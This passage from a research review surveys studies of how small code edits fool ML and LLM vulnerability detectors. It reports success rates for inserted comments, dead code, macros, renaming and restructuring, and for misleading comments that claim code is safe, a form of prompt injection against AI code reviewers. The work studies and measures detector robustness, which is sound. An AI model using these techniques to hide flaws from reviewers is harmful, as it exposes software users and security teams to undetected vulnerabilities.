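| GPT-4o | 65.48% | 71.61% | 42.35% | 19.09% | 87.00% |
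| GPT-5-mini | 18.34% | 28.14% | 21.57% | 17.58% | 44.04% |

For every model, the most effective insertion changed more verdicts than renaming with a name found in the same way. Which insertion was most effective differed between models. Three of the insertions changed almost none of StarCoder2's verdicts, but an unused macro changed 87% of them, so the model would have seemed robust in a test that used only comments and dead branches.

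Sun and colleagues summarise this with a measure they call complete resistance. Let T be the set of flawed functions that a detector catches before any edit, and Rₖ the set of those it still catches after edit k. Then

CR = |R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃ ∩ R₄ ∩ R₅| / |T|

A detector's complete resistance is the share of caught flaws that it still catches after each of the five edits, or 100% minus the last column of the table. It was 56% for GPT-5-mini and at most 13% for the other detectors. Testing a sixth kind of edit could lower these figures but not raise them, so they are upper limits on the share of verdicts that would survive all possible insertions.

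The measure gives an attacker five attempts at each function, which matters most for GPT-5-mini, where no single edit changed more than 28% of verdicts. If the five edits had succeeded independently, at least one would have worked on about 66% of functions. The actual figure was 44%, so the edits must often have worked on the same functions, whose verdicts seem fairly easy to change.

GPT-5-mini caught 73.6% of the 5,000 flaws before any edits and 41.2% when the attacker could choose the best of the five edits. GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 46.0% to 6.0%.

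GPT-5-mini's answers can vary between runs, so some of its reversals might have happened without an edit, but one result suggests that chance caused few of them. The researchers also applied the edits to functions without vulnerabilities, and GPT-5-mini flagged none of the 228 it had correctly labelled benign before. Random variation should have produced a few false alarms, unless the inserted text pushed nearly every answer towards "benign".

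For three of the models, Sun and colleagues also used the detector itself to search for text to insert. CodeAstra then kept its verdict through all five edits on only 4 of 3,454 functions. A comment now changed 69.6% of StarCoder2's verdicts, up from 4.0%. But the success rate of comments against Llama fell from 64.5% to 42.0%, so the search evidently does not reliably find the most effective text.

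### Random and searched text of the same length

Length alone does not explain why long insertions work. When Sun and colleagues filled a comment with random tokens, 13.2% of verdicts changed, compared with 91.5% for text of the same length found by search.

The second figure matches the comment result for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the comparison apparently covers that detector alone. The detector had caught 1,121 flaws before the edits. Even random text in a comment hid about 148 of them, or roughly one in eight. Text found by search hid 1,026, so length alone can't explain the difference.

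The searched text was fairly short. Sun and colleagues give its starting length as 20 but do not say whether this means characters or tokens. They did not repeat the experiment with texts of length 5 or 10, so it does not show how success varies with length. A text chosen for a single function might also be shorter, so the smallest insertion that fools these detectors is still unknown.

Indirect evidence suggests that the added text's share of the function matters little. Text of a fixed length makes up a smaller share of a longer function, so if that share mattered much, the edits should have succeeded noticeably less often on long functions. They succeeded only slightly less often. The correlation between a function's length and the success of the edits was between −0.17 and −0.02, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation.

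Position mattered more. Sun and colleagues tested this by moving the comment to different places and, in a separate test, by moving the searched text from the unused macro's name to its value.

| Detector | Comment before the function | Comment inside | Comment after | Text in macro's name | Text in macro's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91.5% | 69.4% | 84.9% | 85.8% | 55.4% |
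| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.0% | 22.9% | 74.9% | 65.5% | 38.3% |
| CodeAstra | 63.1% | 45.3% | 85.2% | 98.9% | 30.8% |

Comments inside the function fooled all three models less often than comments placed elsewhere. For Llama, moving the comment from the middle to the end more than tripled its success rate. The usual measures of edit size don't capture this difference, because a comment has the same number of tokens and lines wherever it is placed. The main results in the earlier table come from one fixed position for each kind of edit, so they probably understate how often a comment can fool Llama and CodeAstra.

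### Comments that make claims about the code

Most of the texts found by these searches are meaningless to a human reader. A comment can also make a false claim in plain English, such as that the code is safe.

In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) tested false claims of this kind and found almost no overall effect. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one flaw. Eight models reviewed every program twice, once without comments and once with comments meant to hide the flaw. The paper prints one example of such a comment, which is four lines long.

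| Model | Flaws caught without comments | Flaws caught with misleading comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Individual verdicts changed, but in both directions. The five commercial models missed 14 flaws they had caught in the uncommented code, and caught 13 they had missed. For the three open models, the figures were 34 and 40.

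The attack success rate can mislead because it ignores changes from wrong to right. The open models caught 195 flaws without comments and missed 34 of those when misleading comments were added, a success rate of 17%. But they caught slightly more flaws in total with the comments. Thornton ran each version only once and expected repeated runs to agree, but similar numbers of changes in each direction are what we would expect from chance. If a detector's answers vary between runs, any edit will seem to fool it by this measure, even one that does nothing.

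Thornton's result rules out a large effect from these particular comments, but the test could easily have missed a small one. If a model had lost five verdicts out of 100 and gained none, the difference would still have fallen just short of statistical significance. The scoring may also have counted some misses as detections, because a reply only had to contain a keyword for the flaw, and a model could pick up that word from the comment. An audit found one such case among 14 replies to a more elaborate set of comments.

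Wu and Nita-Rotaru reached nearly the opposite conclusion with ALIBI. They tested four detectors on the 125 null-pointer flaws described earlier, changing only the comments in each function. The attack success rate was above 90% on all four detectors and 100% on one. OpenVul (4 billion parameters) and VulnLLM-R (7 billion) are small models trained to find vulnerabilities. Vul-RAG gives GPT-4o-mini similar known flaws for comparison, and VulTrial has several GPT-4o agents debate each function before a final verdict.

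The results most likely disagree because ALIBI's comments were found by search, while Thornton wrote the comments once and did not adapt them to any model. Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried simple, unadapted comments, which did far worse than the searched ones. Random text also did far worse than searched text of equal length, although that text, unlike the comments, had no meaning.

The type of flaw may also have mattered. Whether a pointer can be null often depends on code elsewhere in the project, so a comment falsely saying that it can't be is hard to check. Many of the flaws in Thornton's study were visible in the program itself. The two studies also share no models, and ALIBI's detectors use older or much smaller models than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It would be useful to know how those two models respond to comments found by search.

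The length of a misleading comment may matter more than the length of a meaningless one. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) added varying amounts of deceptive text to malicious scripts and asked language models to classify them. SecurityBrief Asia's *Cloudflare warns of AI code review prompt injection* (2026) reports that, across seven models, the ratio of deceptive comments to code mattered more than blunt manipulation. This result may not carry over to finding accidental flaws, which is a different task from recognising malicious scripts.

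There is very little evidence about detectors built on the newest models. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) reports that adding a comment made GPT-6 Astra lose a real finding in one of three runs. Three runs are far too few to estimate a rate, and nobody seems to have published a larger test of added comments or code that never runs on detectors of this generation.

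### Agents that can run the code

Two 2026 studies tested inert insertions on agents that can run the suspect program, but in both, the agents had a task other than labelling code as vulnerable or not. No one seems to have published a test of whether insertions chosen by search can fool a detector that runs code.

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) used 16 small security challenges in Python. In each, an agent had to recover a secret value and could run commands and scripts to do so. Nine language models, some at two reasoning settings, tried each version of each challenge five times.

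| Added to the program | Challenges solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% |
| Comments | 97.0% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% |
| Unused functions | 94.3% |
| Loops that never run | 88.5% |
| A mixture of all four | 64.0% |

The mixture did by far the most damage, even though Honarvar and colleagues limited the amount of each kind so that the program grew about as much as it did with one kind alone. Here too, similar amounts of added text had very different effects.

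However, the edits mostly slowed the agents down and seldom misled them. Across the whole experiment, which also included heavy obfuscation, 97.9% of failures occurred because the agent used up its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it repeatedly gave wrong answers. Three easy challenges, which almost every agent solved after any edit, also raise all the percentages in the table.

Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*. They gave the agent a whole C or C++ project and asked it to produce an input that made the project crash. GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original projects and 53.3% of the time after the researchers inserted dead code.

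That drop may partly be noise. The success rates for individual edits in this comparison are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 attempts for each edit. If so, the agent had six fewer successes when dead code was added, but it also had three fewer when comments were removed and two more when the code was merely reformatted. Renaming identifiers had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate to 23.3%.

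A failure on this task also doesn't mean that the agent labeled the code safe. Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed attempts on projects they had edited in other ways. In about 80% of them, the agent had submitted an input meant to cause a crash, but it did not trigger the flaw.

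## Do larger, structural changes succeed more often?

Attacks that both restructure code and rename identifiers have some of the highest published success rates, but the size of their edits may not be the reason. These attacks can also use more kinds of edit, and the few studies that vary only the amount of change have had mixed results.

Some studies rewrite every program by a fixed rule, as in the ZigZag experiments, while others search for edits that fool a particular detector.

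### Fixed rewrites on whole test sets

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, applied four rewrites to a test set of 23,144 functions:

- reversing a comparison, so that `i < len` becomes `len > i`;
- exchanging `for` and `while` loops;
- splitting a compound condition into separate branches;
- negating a condition and swapping the two branches that depend on it.

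They changed one place at a time. A function with five suitable places therefore produced five edited versions, and the whole set produced 48,182.

Splitting conditions lowered the models' performance by 1.3% on average, while swapping branches lowered it by 15.8%. The other two rewrites fell in between. UniXCoder, a small pre-trained code model, lost only 0.1% on average.

Swapping two long branches is a large edit by token distance, so these results fit the idea that larger edits do more damage, but those of another experiment in the same study don't. Li, Qi and colleagues replaced every variable, parameter and string with a neutral placeholder, which would change 14 of the toy function's 52 tokens. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of a model's accuracy on flawed functions and its accuracy on sound ones) fell by only 1%.

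The researchers suggest that swapping branches separates related lines, which makes it harder for the models to follow values through the code. In some cases, the reason may simply be that a swap moves the flawed lines past the first 512 tokens of a function, which is all that most of the small models read. A function with many branches also counts many times in the edited set behind the 15.8% figure. If such functions are harder to classify anyway, and the researchers did not weight the originals in the same way, part of the drop is unrelated to the edit.

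*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector that cuts a program down to a slice, which a language model then classifies. The table shows the detector's results on two sets of real functions.

| Edit | PrimeVul, recall | PrimeVul, precision | SVEN, recall | SVEN, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 100% | 95.3% | 55.9% |
| All parameters renamed | 47.5% | 100% | 69.8% | 54.9% |
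| Unexecuted code added | 32.5% | 100% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Body moved into a new function | 67.5% | 67.5% | 86.8% | 58.6% |

Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are flawed. Removing comments changed nothing, because the slices never include them. On a third set, of C programs written by language models, no edit changed recall by more than one percentage point.

The PrimeVul test set has only 40 flawed and 40 sound functions. Moving the body into a new function raised the number of flaws caught from 18 to 27, but also raised false alarms from 0 to 13. Lekssays and colleagues say the edits generally raise recall and lower precision on this dataset, but in their figures only this edit does both. Adding unexecuted code lowered recall, reducing the flaws caught from 18 to 13.

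On SVEN, moving a function's whole body lowered the detector's recall by 9 points, while renaming the parameters, a smaller change, lowered it by 26. Adding unexecuted code lowered recall by 33 points, but it also reduced the share of sound functions that the detector flagged from about 75% to 37%, and accuracy rose slightly. This edit seems mostly to have lowered the scores of vulnerable and sound code alike, so a lower threshold might recover many of the lost detections.

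### One edit or every possible edit

*AdVul*, by Katoh, Pei and Xie, tests the effect of size most directly. For each kind of edit, they made one random change to each program, then made every possible change of that kind. They tested three detectors: LineVul, which uses a transformer (the architecture behind language models), VulDeePecker, a recurrent network, and ReGVD, a graph network. The table shows each detector's accuracy.

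| Kind of edit | LineVul, one | LineVul, all | VulDeePecker, one | VulDeePecker, all | ReGVD, one | ReGVD, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.1% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Add an unused variable | 90.2% | 85.9% | 84.5% | 66.5% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Reverse a comparison | 98.3% | 98.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% | 59.1% | 59.0% |
| Add brackets | 99.1% | 99.1% | 90.8% | 90.1% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
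| Add a tab | 99.0% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 85.4% | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Remove a tab | 98.6% | 8.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 59.2% | 59.2% |

In most rows, making every possible change did little more than making one. Unused variables are an exception for VulDeePecker, whose accuracy fell by 6 points after one addition and by 24 after many.

The other exception is removing all the tabs, which a C compiler ignores. This cut LineVul's accuracy from 99.1% to 8.7%. Only 5.7% of the functions in this dataset are vulnerable, so a detector that flagged every function would be about 5.7% accurate. LineVul therefore evidently flagged nearly every safe function as vulnerable, which would not help someone hide a flaw.

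Katoh and colleagues then searched for combinations of these edits. They used 100 flawed and 100 sound programs that each detector had classified correctly, and allowed up to ten rounds of edits. Their best results were:

| Detector | Success rate | Average number of edits | Flaws hidden, of 100 | False alarms caused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineVul | 42.0% | 1.83 | 8 | 76 |
| VulDeePecker | 44.5% | 1.42 | 57 | 32 |
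| ReGVD | 67.5% | 1.70 | 41 | 94 |

LineVul and VulDeePecker have similar success rates, but the attack hid seven times as many flaws from VulDeePecker as from LineVul. Successful attacks on VulDeePecker averaged 1.42 edits, so at least 58% of them made exactly one edit. A single small change was therefore enough for at least a quarter of the 200 programs.

The effects of several edits don't simply add up. In one example, LineVul gave a flawed program a score above 0.9999. An unused variable and an extra tab lowered the score to 0.9943, and a second extra tab lowered it to 0.3372. The search tries single edits first, so the last tab probably would not have fooled the detector without the two earlier edits, even though they had barely changed the score.

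### Renaming and restructuring together

*HogVul* reports that its mix of renaming and restructuring changed 87.5% of correct verdicts, averaged over three datasets and three detectors. ALERT's renames changed 61.1% and DIP's dead code changed 62.2%, so HogVul's average advantage was about 26 percentage points.

That comparison somewhat favors HogVul, because an attacker could use whichever of the older methods works better on a given detector. The better of the two averaged 70.7%, which reduces HogVul's lead to about 17 points. Trying both on every program and counting a success when either one works would reduce it further.

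The number of queries doesn't explain the rest of HogVul's lead. With 30,000 queries in total on the Devign functions, HogVul attacked 436 programs and succeeded on 88%. DIP attacked 135 and succeeded on 71%, while ALERT attacked 76 and succeeded on 66%. HogVul needed fewer queries per program, partly because a successful attack can stop early.

Another possibility is that HogVul searches better than ALERT, whatever kind of edit it makes. The paper's comparison with newer attacks on Devign gives this some support.

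| Attack | What it changes | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGen | Names | 76.07% | 81.63% | 96.25% |
| CODA | Names and structure | 83.27% | 86.54% | 95.02% |
| SLODA | Whole statements | 91.52% | 89.11% | – |
| HogVul | Names and structure | 87.79% | 91.60% | 97.28% |

ITGen's figures come from its own paper, and HogVul's result for CodeBERT is 89.71% elsewhere in the same study. The attacks that change more than names did better on CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but on CodeT5 renaming alone came within about one point of HogVul. GCGS, the renaming attack by Štorek and colleagues, changed 93% of CodeBERT's verdicts on functions from the same dataset by renaming an average of two identifiers. HogVul's large lead over ALERT is therefore partly due to ALERT's weaknesses.

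Du, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statement-level Adversarial Attack on Vulnerability Detection Models via Out-Of-Distribution Features* that renaming affects too few of a program's tokens. Their attack, SLODA, changes whole statements, using features unlike those in the detector's training data, and they report that it outperformed four earlier attacks across 12 models. This is the clearest argument in these studies for larger edits. But SLODA also chooses statements that are unfamiliar to the detector, so its success could come from either the size of the edits or their unfamiliarity.

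Strike also combines renaming with structural edits. Duan and colleagues report its success and how similar the edited code is to the original. The figures below are averages for vulnerability detection.

| Attack | What it changes | Success rate | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Names and structure | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| CODA | Names and structure | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| ALERT | Names | Just over 60% | 97.7% |

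Strike and ALERT changed the code by almost the same amount on this measure, but their success rates differed by more than 35 percentage points. CODA changed it the most and still succeeded less often than Strike. However, the detectors were only about 64% accurate on unedited code, so many of their correct predictions may have been easy to change. Strike succeeded at least 97% of the time both at hiding flaws and at causing false alarms.

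Comparing versions of Strike with some edits removed gives a better idea of what each kind contributes.

| Version of Strike | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 76.95% | 65.86% | 64.74% |
| Without structural edits | 63.04% | 53.23% | 48.38% |
| Without renaming | 28.89% | 29.31% | 37.52% |

Renaming alone worked better than all the structural edits together on every model. These results are averages over three tasks, only one of which is vulnerability detection, so the ranking could differ for detectors. But it agrees with Du and colleagues' earlier result that MHM's renames fooled CodeBERT far more often than coding-style changes did.

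Attack success can depend more on the detector and the information available to the attacker than on the kind of edit. *Shield broken* tests attacks that receive only the detector's verdict, without a score. Its own method, SVulAttack, succeeded against LineVul 49.0% of the time, which the paper reports as 150.0% better than DIP and 240.3% better than CODA. Those figures imply success rates of about 20% for DIP and 14% for CODA, although CODA reached 93% in the Strike experiments.

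### Different edits of about the same size

Jung, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the size of the change constant in *AdvCodeGen*. A language model rewrote each function four times, following rules for control structures, nesting, names and types, or operators. The median rewrite changed about 38 tokens, close to the figure for the four older attacks in the comparison, which mostly rename identifiers or insert dead code.

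Across six detectors and two datasets, AdvCodeGen hid about half of the flaws the detectors had caught. The older attacks averaged 11% to 17%. The amount of change was similar, which suggests that the kind of change matters. The ranking reversed for GraphCodeBERT on the BigVul dataset, where ALERT succeeded 52.1% of the time and AdvCodeGen only 14.4%. Jung and colleagues suggest that GraphCodeBERT's use of data flow protects it from structural edits but leaves it sensitive to names.

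They also applied each rule once, on its own. The token counts below are edit distances for the paper's short examples, except the loop's count, which comes from the toy function.

| Single edit | Tokens changed | CodeT5, BigVul | CodeT5, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, BigVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder an expression | 4 | 33.8% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| Write `ptr->x` as `(*ptr).x` | 4 | 33.2% | 23.8% | 9.4% |
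| Add brackets | 4 | 54.1% | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Store a result in a temporary variable | 6 | 77.5% | 2.1% | 18.0% |
| Nest a branch inside `if (1)` | 6 | 69.7% | 44.0% | 13.9% |
| Change `for` to `while` | 12 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 5.1% |

For CodeT5 on BigVul, the 4-token edits succeeded less often than the larger ones, but edits of 6 and 12 tokens succeeded about equally often. The other two columns show no clear pattern. Each row also covers only functions that contain the relevant construct, so the rows describe different sets of programs.

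On BigVul, one simple rename by the language model hid a surprisingly high 56.7% of the flaws that CodeT5 had caught. ALERT, which searches for effective names and can change many of them, hid only 2.8%. The new name seems unlikely to explain this difference.

When a language model rewrites a function, it may also change the spacing or drop comments. Katoh and colleagues found, on the same BigVul data, that LineVul depends heavily on tabs. Asking the language model for a transformed version, without giving it a rule or mentioning fooling a detector, hid 50.0% of the flaws from CodeT5. A useful control would be to have the model copy out each function unchanged. The Tigress experiments lack a similar control.

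Some rewrites may also have changed what the program does. One printed example turns an `if` into a `switch` that runs the original branch only when the condition equals 1, although in C any nonzero value is true. Another adds an empty case for 0 that falls through into the code for 1. In a separate set of 160 C++ programs with tests, all still passed after one rewrite, but only 149 passed after four. Larger edits give the language model more chances to make a mistake, and some of those mistakes could remove the flaw.

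### How success changes with the size limit

A higher limit on edit size can't make an attacker's task harder, since it still permits every smaller edit. The more useful question is how much each increase helps the attacker, and few studies publish enough results to answer it.

A modest increase in size made a considerable difference for two attacks. Du and colleagues found that letting MHM change three names instead of one multiplied its success rate by about 1.7 in most kinds of statement. *EaTVul* (2024), which inserts code snippets, reports success rates above 83% for snippet sizes greater than 2, and mostly 100% at size 4.

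In AdVul's results for LineVul, by contrast, giving the search a wider choice of places to edit raised success more than allowing extra rounds did. Doubling the maximum number of rounds from 10 to 20 raised success from 38.5% to 39.0%, or one more program out of 200. Letting the search choose from 15 short stretches of code instead of 5 raised success from 33.5% to 42.0%, while the average number of edits rose only from 1.60 to 1.88.

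Combined attacks benefit from this kind of choice even when their edits are small. A rename may fool the detector on some programs where no loop rewrite does, while a loop rewrite may work on others where no rename does. An attack that can try both will succeed on more programs than one limited to either, without making a larger change to any of them.

Average edit size can also mislead, because it leaves out the programs that an attack failed to flip. Suppose one program needs a single edit and another needs ten. A weak attack that flips only the first averages 1 edit, and a stronger attack that flips both averages 5.5. The stronger attack appears to succeed by making larger edits, although it made the same edit to the first program.

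Strike complicates the comparison further because it works in stages. It inserts dead code, then rewrites control structures, reorders statements and finally renames identifiers, stopping as soon as the detector's verdict changes. If a stage fails to change the verdict, the best edits so far normally carry over to the next. A program that changes the verdict only after renaming may therefore include unnecessary structural edits, while one that succeeds at the first stage contains only a few added lines. Strike's average similarity of 97.4% includes both kinds of program.

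## Why can a small change move the verdict at all?

A program's margin is the distance between its score and the detector's threshold. An edit changes the verdict when it moves the score past the threshold, so a program with a small margin needs only a small change in score. A small edit can also change the score substantially if the detector puts a lot of weight on something that is easy to edit.

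### A detector that adds up tokens

Suppose a detector scores a function by counting a few kinds of token:

S = 0.5 · (uses of `buf`) + 0.3 · (uses of `len`) + 0.2 · (uses of `for`) − 0.4 · (words in comments) − 2.3

The detector labels the function vulnerable if S is above 0. The weights are made up, but a detector could learn similar ones from examples in which copying loops often overflowed and commented code was usually safe.

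The toy function from the first section contains `buf` three times, `len` three times and `for` once, so S = 1.5 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 2.3 = 0.3. A single word in a comment lowers the score to −0.1 and changes the verdict.

A longer function with five uses of `buf`, three of `len` and two `for` loops scores 2.5 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 2.3 = 1.5. Adding three comment words lowers the score to 0.3, and a fourth lowers it to −0.1. If m is the margin and each added token lowers the score by w, the number of tokens needed is m/w, rounded up.

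A larger margin doesn't make a program harder to fool with every kind of edit. Renaming `buf` to a name with no weight lowers the first score by 1.5 and the second by 2.5, so one rename is enough to change the verdict on either function.

The repair, `if (len > 16) return;`, adds another use of `len`. This raises the toy function's score from 0.3 to 0.6, so the detector rates the function as more likely to be vulnerable after the fix than before it.

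Real detectors usually report a probability p. Changes in p look small near 0 and 1, so the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are a better scale for margins. With a threshold of 0.5, a program at 0.51 has a log-odds margin of 0.04, and one at 0.99 has a margin of 4.6. In the example from Katoh and colleagues in the previous section, LineVul's score fell from above 0.9999 to 0.9943 and then to 0.3372. In log-odds, it fell from above 9.2 to 5.2 and then to −0.7. The first two edits lowered the probability by less than 0.01, but they covered more than 40% of the log-odds distance to the threshold.

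In a neural network, a token's effect depends on its surroundings, so the network doesn't simply add up a weight for each token. Sun and colleagues found that the same comment had very different effects when placed before, inside and after a function.

Attack studies rarely publish the original scores of the programs they flip, so most evidence about their distance from the decision threshold is indirect. Random text in a comment changed about one in eight of one model's correct verdicts, and those functions were probably close to the threshold. Text found by search seems to push many functions well past it. When Sun and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, at least one edit succeeded on 87.0% of functions at temperature 0, where the model gives its most probable answer, and on 85.2% at temperature 0.7, where its answers are more random. If most of the edited functions had ended up just past the threshold,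 the extra randomness should have reversed many of those verdicts. This evidence is only suggestive, because changes in both directions could have cancelled out in the average.

### Words that go with the label

The toy detector relies on surface features, which are properties of the text that correlate with one label in the training data but don't make code vulnerable or safe. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) tested how well a detector can perform with such features by training a simple classifier on word counts, without word order or any structure.

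A classifier that only counts words labeled 63.2% of the Devign test functions correctly. The CodeBERT detector that Yang and colleagues attacked with ALERT was right on 63.76% of functions from the same dataset. This doesn't prove that CodeBERT only counts words, but its accuracy is no evidence that it does more. On BigVul, the word counter reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86%, against 96% for the best published detector. On DiverseVul it reached only 11%, against 48%, so word counts are much less useful on some datasets.

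Detectors may depend on surface features because a single function often doesn't show whether it is vulnerable, so a detector that receives only the function has to rely on whatever usually accompanies a flaw. Risse and colleagues examined 300 functions labeled "vulnerable" and found that 151 were the source of a vulnerability. In all 151 cases, they needed information from outside the function to be sure. For 82 of 90 functions labeled "sound", they were able to construct a setting in which the function would be vulnerable. Requiring certainty is a strict standard, since a reviewer could reasonably flag the toy function's missing check without knowing its callers.

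Sun and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They removed only the comments and preprocessor lines from the code, then reran the detectors. The table shows the share of functions flagged as vulnerable. They published the effect on flawed functions for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Flawed functions, original | Flawed functions, text removed | Sound functions, original | Sound functions, text removed |
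|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 22.4% | 23.6% | 11.0% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 18.0% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 69.1% | 70.0% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | – | 36.2% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | – | 54.4% | 56.2% |

Llama's detections rose from 1,552 to 1,685 (8.6%). CodeAstra's rose by only three, but it flagged 33 fewer of the 500 sound functions, so comments do seem to affect it. Llama flagged six more sound functions and GPT-5-mini nine more, but these increases could be chance.

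Some of the removed text could affect the program, because deleting a preprocessor line can activate code that the compiler would have skipped. But only 12.8% of the functions contained such lines, while 57.0% contained comments, so comments probably account for most of the effect.

### Does the detector notice the repair?

A detector that recognises a flaw should change its verdict when a programmer removes the flaw. Researchers test this with pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A detector can classify both functions correctly, flag both, clear both, or clear the vulnerable one and flag the repaired one.

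Ding and colleagues found that a fine-tuned StarCoder2 model labeled both functions correctly in 2.3% of their PrimeVul pairs and labeled both safe in 88.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, labeled both correctly in 12.9% of pairs and labeled both vulnerable in 54.3%. Random guessing got 22.7% of pairs right.

The comparison with random guessing is a little unfair to the models, because a guesser also reverses about a quarter of the pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, propose a better baseline. Imagine a detector that flags every function with the same probability p, whatever the code. Its expected results are:

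- both flagged: p²
- both cleared: (1 − p)²
- right: p(1 − p)
- reversed: p(1 − p)

The share of pairs it gets right minus the share it reverses is therefore zero for every p. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 12.9 − 8.3 = 4.6 points, slightly better than guessing.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 language models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. Four of the results were:

| Model | Right | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Right minus reversed |
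|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 points |

These four models did better than the baseline, but for 37 of the 68 the difference could have been due to chance. Nearly all the models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than they would have if the two verdicts were independent. Their answers evidently depended mostly on the text the two functions share.

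Older detectors did no better. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) trained six code models, including CodeBERT, on Devign. Average accuracy was 65.7% on the usual test and 43.4% on pairs. A detector that gives both functions in a pair the same verdict scores exactly 50%, so 43.4% would mean that the models reversed more pairs than they got right. However, the recall and false alarm rates in the same study imply an accuracy of about 55%. The two figures may come from different stages of training, but both are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

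A detector that never changes its verdict resists every attack, so missing a repair doesn't by itself make a detector easy to fool. It is more telling when a detector misses the repair but changes its verdict in response to inert text, as Llama 3.1 8B seems to do. At least one of the five edits by Sun and colleagues changed almost every correct "vulnerable" verdict it gave. In the pairs test, its verdicts favoured the right function only 50% to 52% of the time, where 50% is chance. The two studies used different prompts and functions, so running both tests on the same code would be better.

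Some pairs may be impossible to decide from the function alone, and Cichoń and Dmitruk didn't measure how well people do on them. To check whether the models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer) differ between the two functions, they trained a simple classifier on these activations. It picked out the vulnerable function in about 78% of pairs of nearly equal length, although the models' own verdicts were close to chance. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 64%. So the activations contain some usable information that the verdicts don't reflect. That information may not be about the flaw, though, because the activation classifier's accuracy fell to about 55% when the repair had removed code instead of adding it. This suggests that it mostly recognises added code.

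### Lucky verdicts and frequent alarms

The attack success rate leaves out a detector's original mistakes, but it still includes verdicts that were right by luck. Suppose a detector recognises a share k of functions and guesses the rest at random, with an even chance of being right. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2. If its accuracy is 64%, k is 28%, so in 100 functions it recognises 28 and guesses another 36 correctly, which means more than half of its correct verdicts are luck. For the CodeBERT detector that Du and colleagues tested on OWASP programs, which was 98.7% accurate, the same calculation gives only about 1%.

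If verdicts that are correct by luck tend to have small margins, that could help explain why ALERT changed 54% of CodeBERT's correct verdicts on Devign but only 4% on OWASP. The calculation is crude, because a detector can also be right with high confidence for a bad reason.

Accuracy matters for Strike too, because its target models were only about 64% accurate. Duan and colleagues changed nearly all of the models' correct verdicts. That is too many to explain by luck alone, but it is weak evidence of how a good detector would fare. The same three models were 96% to 97% accurate at clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and Strike's average success rate there was 35.5%. The tasks differ in other ways, so the lower rate can't be attributed to accuracy alone.

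A detector can also look robust because it flags nearly everything. If the last number in the toy detector were −0.3 instead of −2.3, every score would rise by 2. Hiding the toy function's flaw would then take six comment words instead of one, but the detector would be no better at recognising overflows.

This complicates the result for GPT-5-mini, which resisted the edits by Sun and colleagues far better than the other models. It also flagged more than half of the sound functions, so many of its correct detections may reflect a general tendency to flag code. That tendency can't fully explain its resistance, because CodeAstra flagged even more sound functions and the edits still hid nearly all the flaws it had caught. CodeAstra flagged sound functions about as often as flawed ones, whereas GPT-5-mini's rate was 19 points higher for flawed functions, the largest difference in the table. Recognising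 flaws may therefore account for some of GPT-5-mini's resistance.

Researchers could help settle this by applying the same five edits to the 272 sound functions that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged. About 56% of its correct detections survived all five edits. If its false alarms survived just as often, the model's resistance to the edits would have little to do with recognising flaws.

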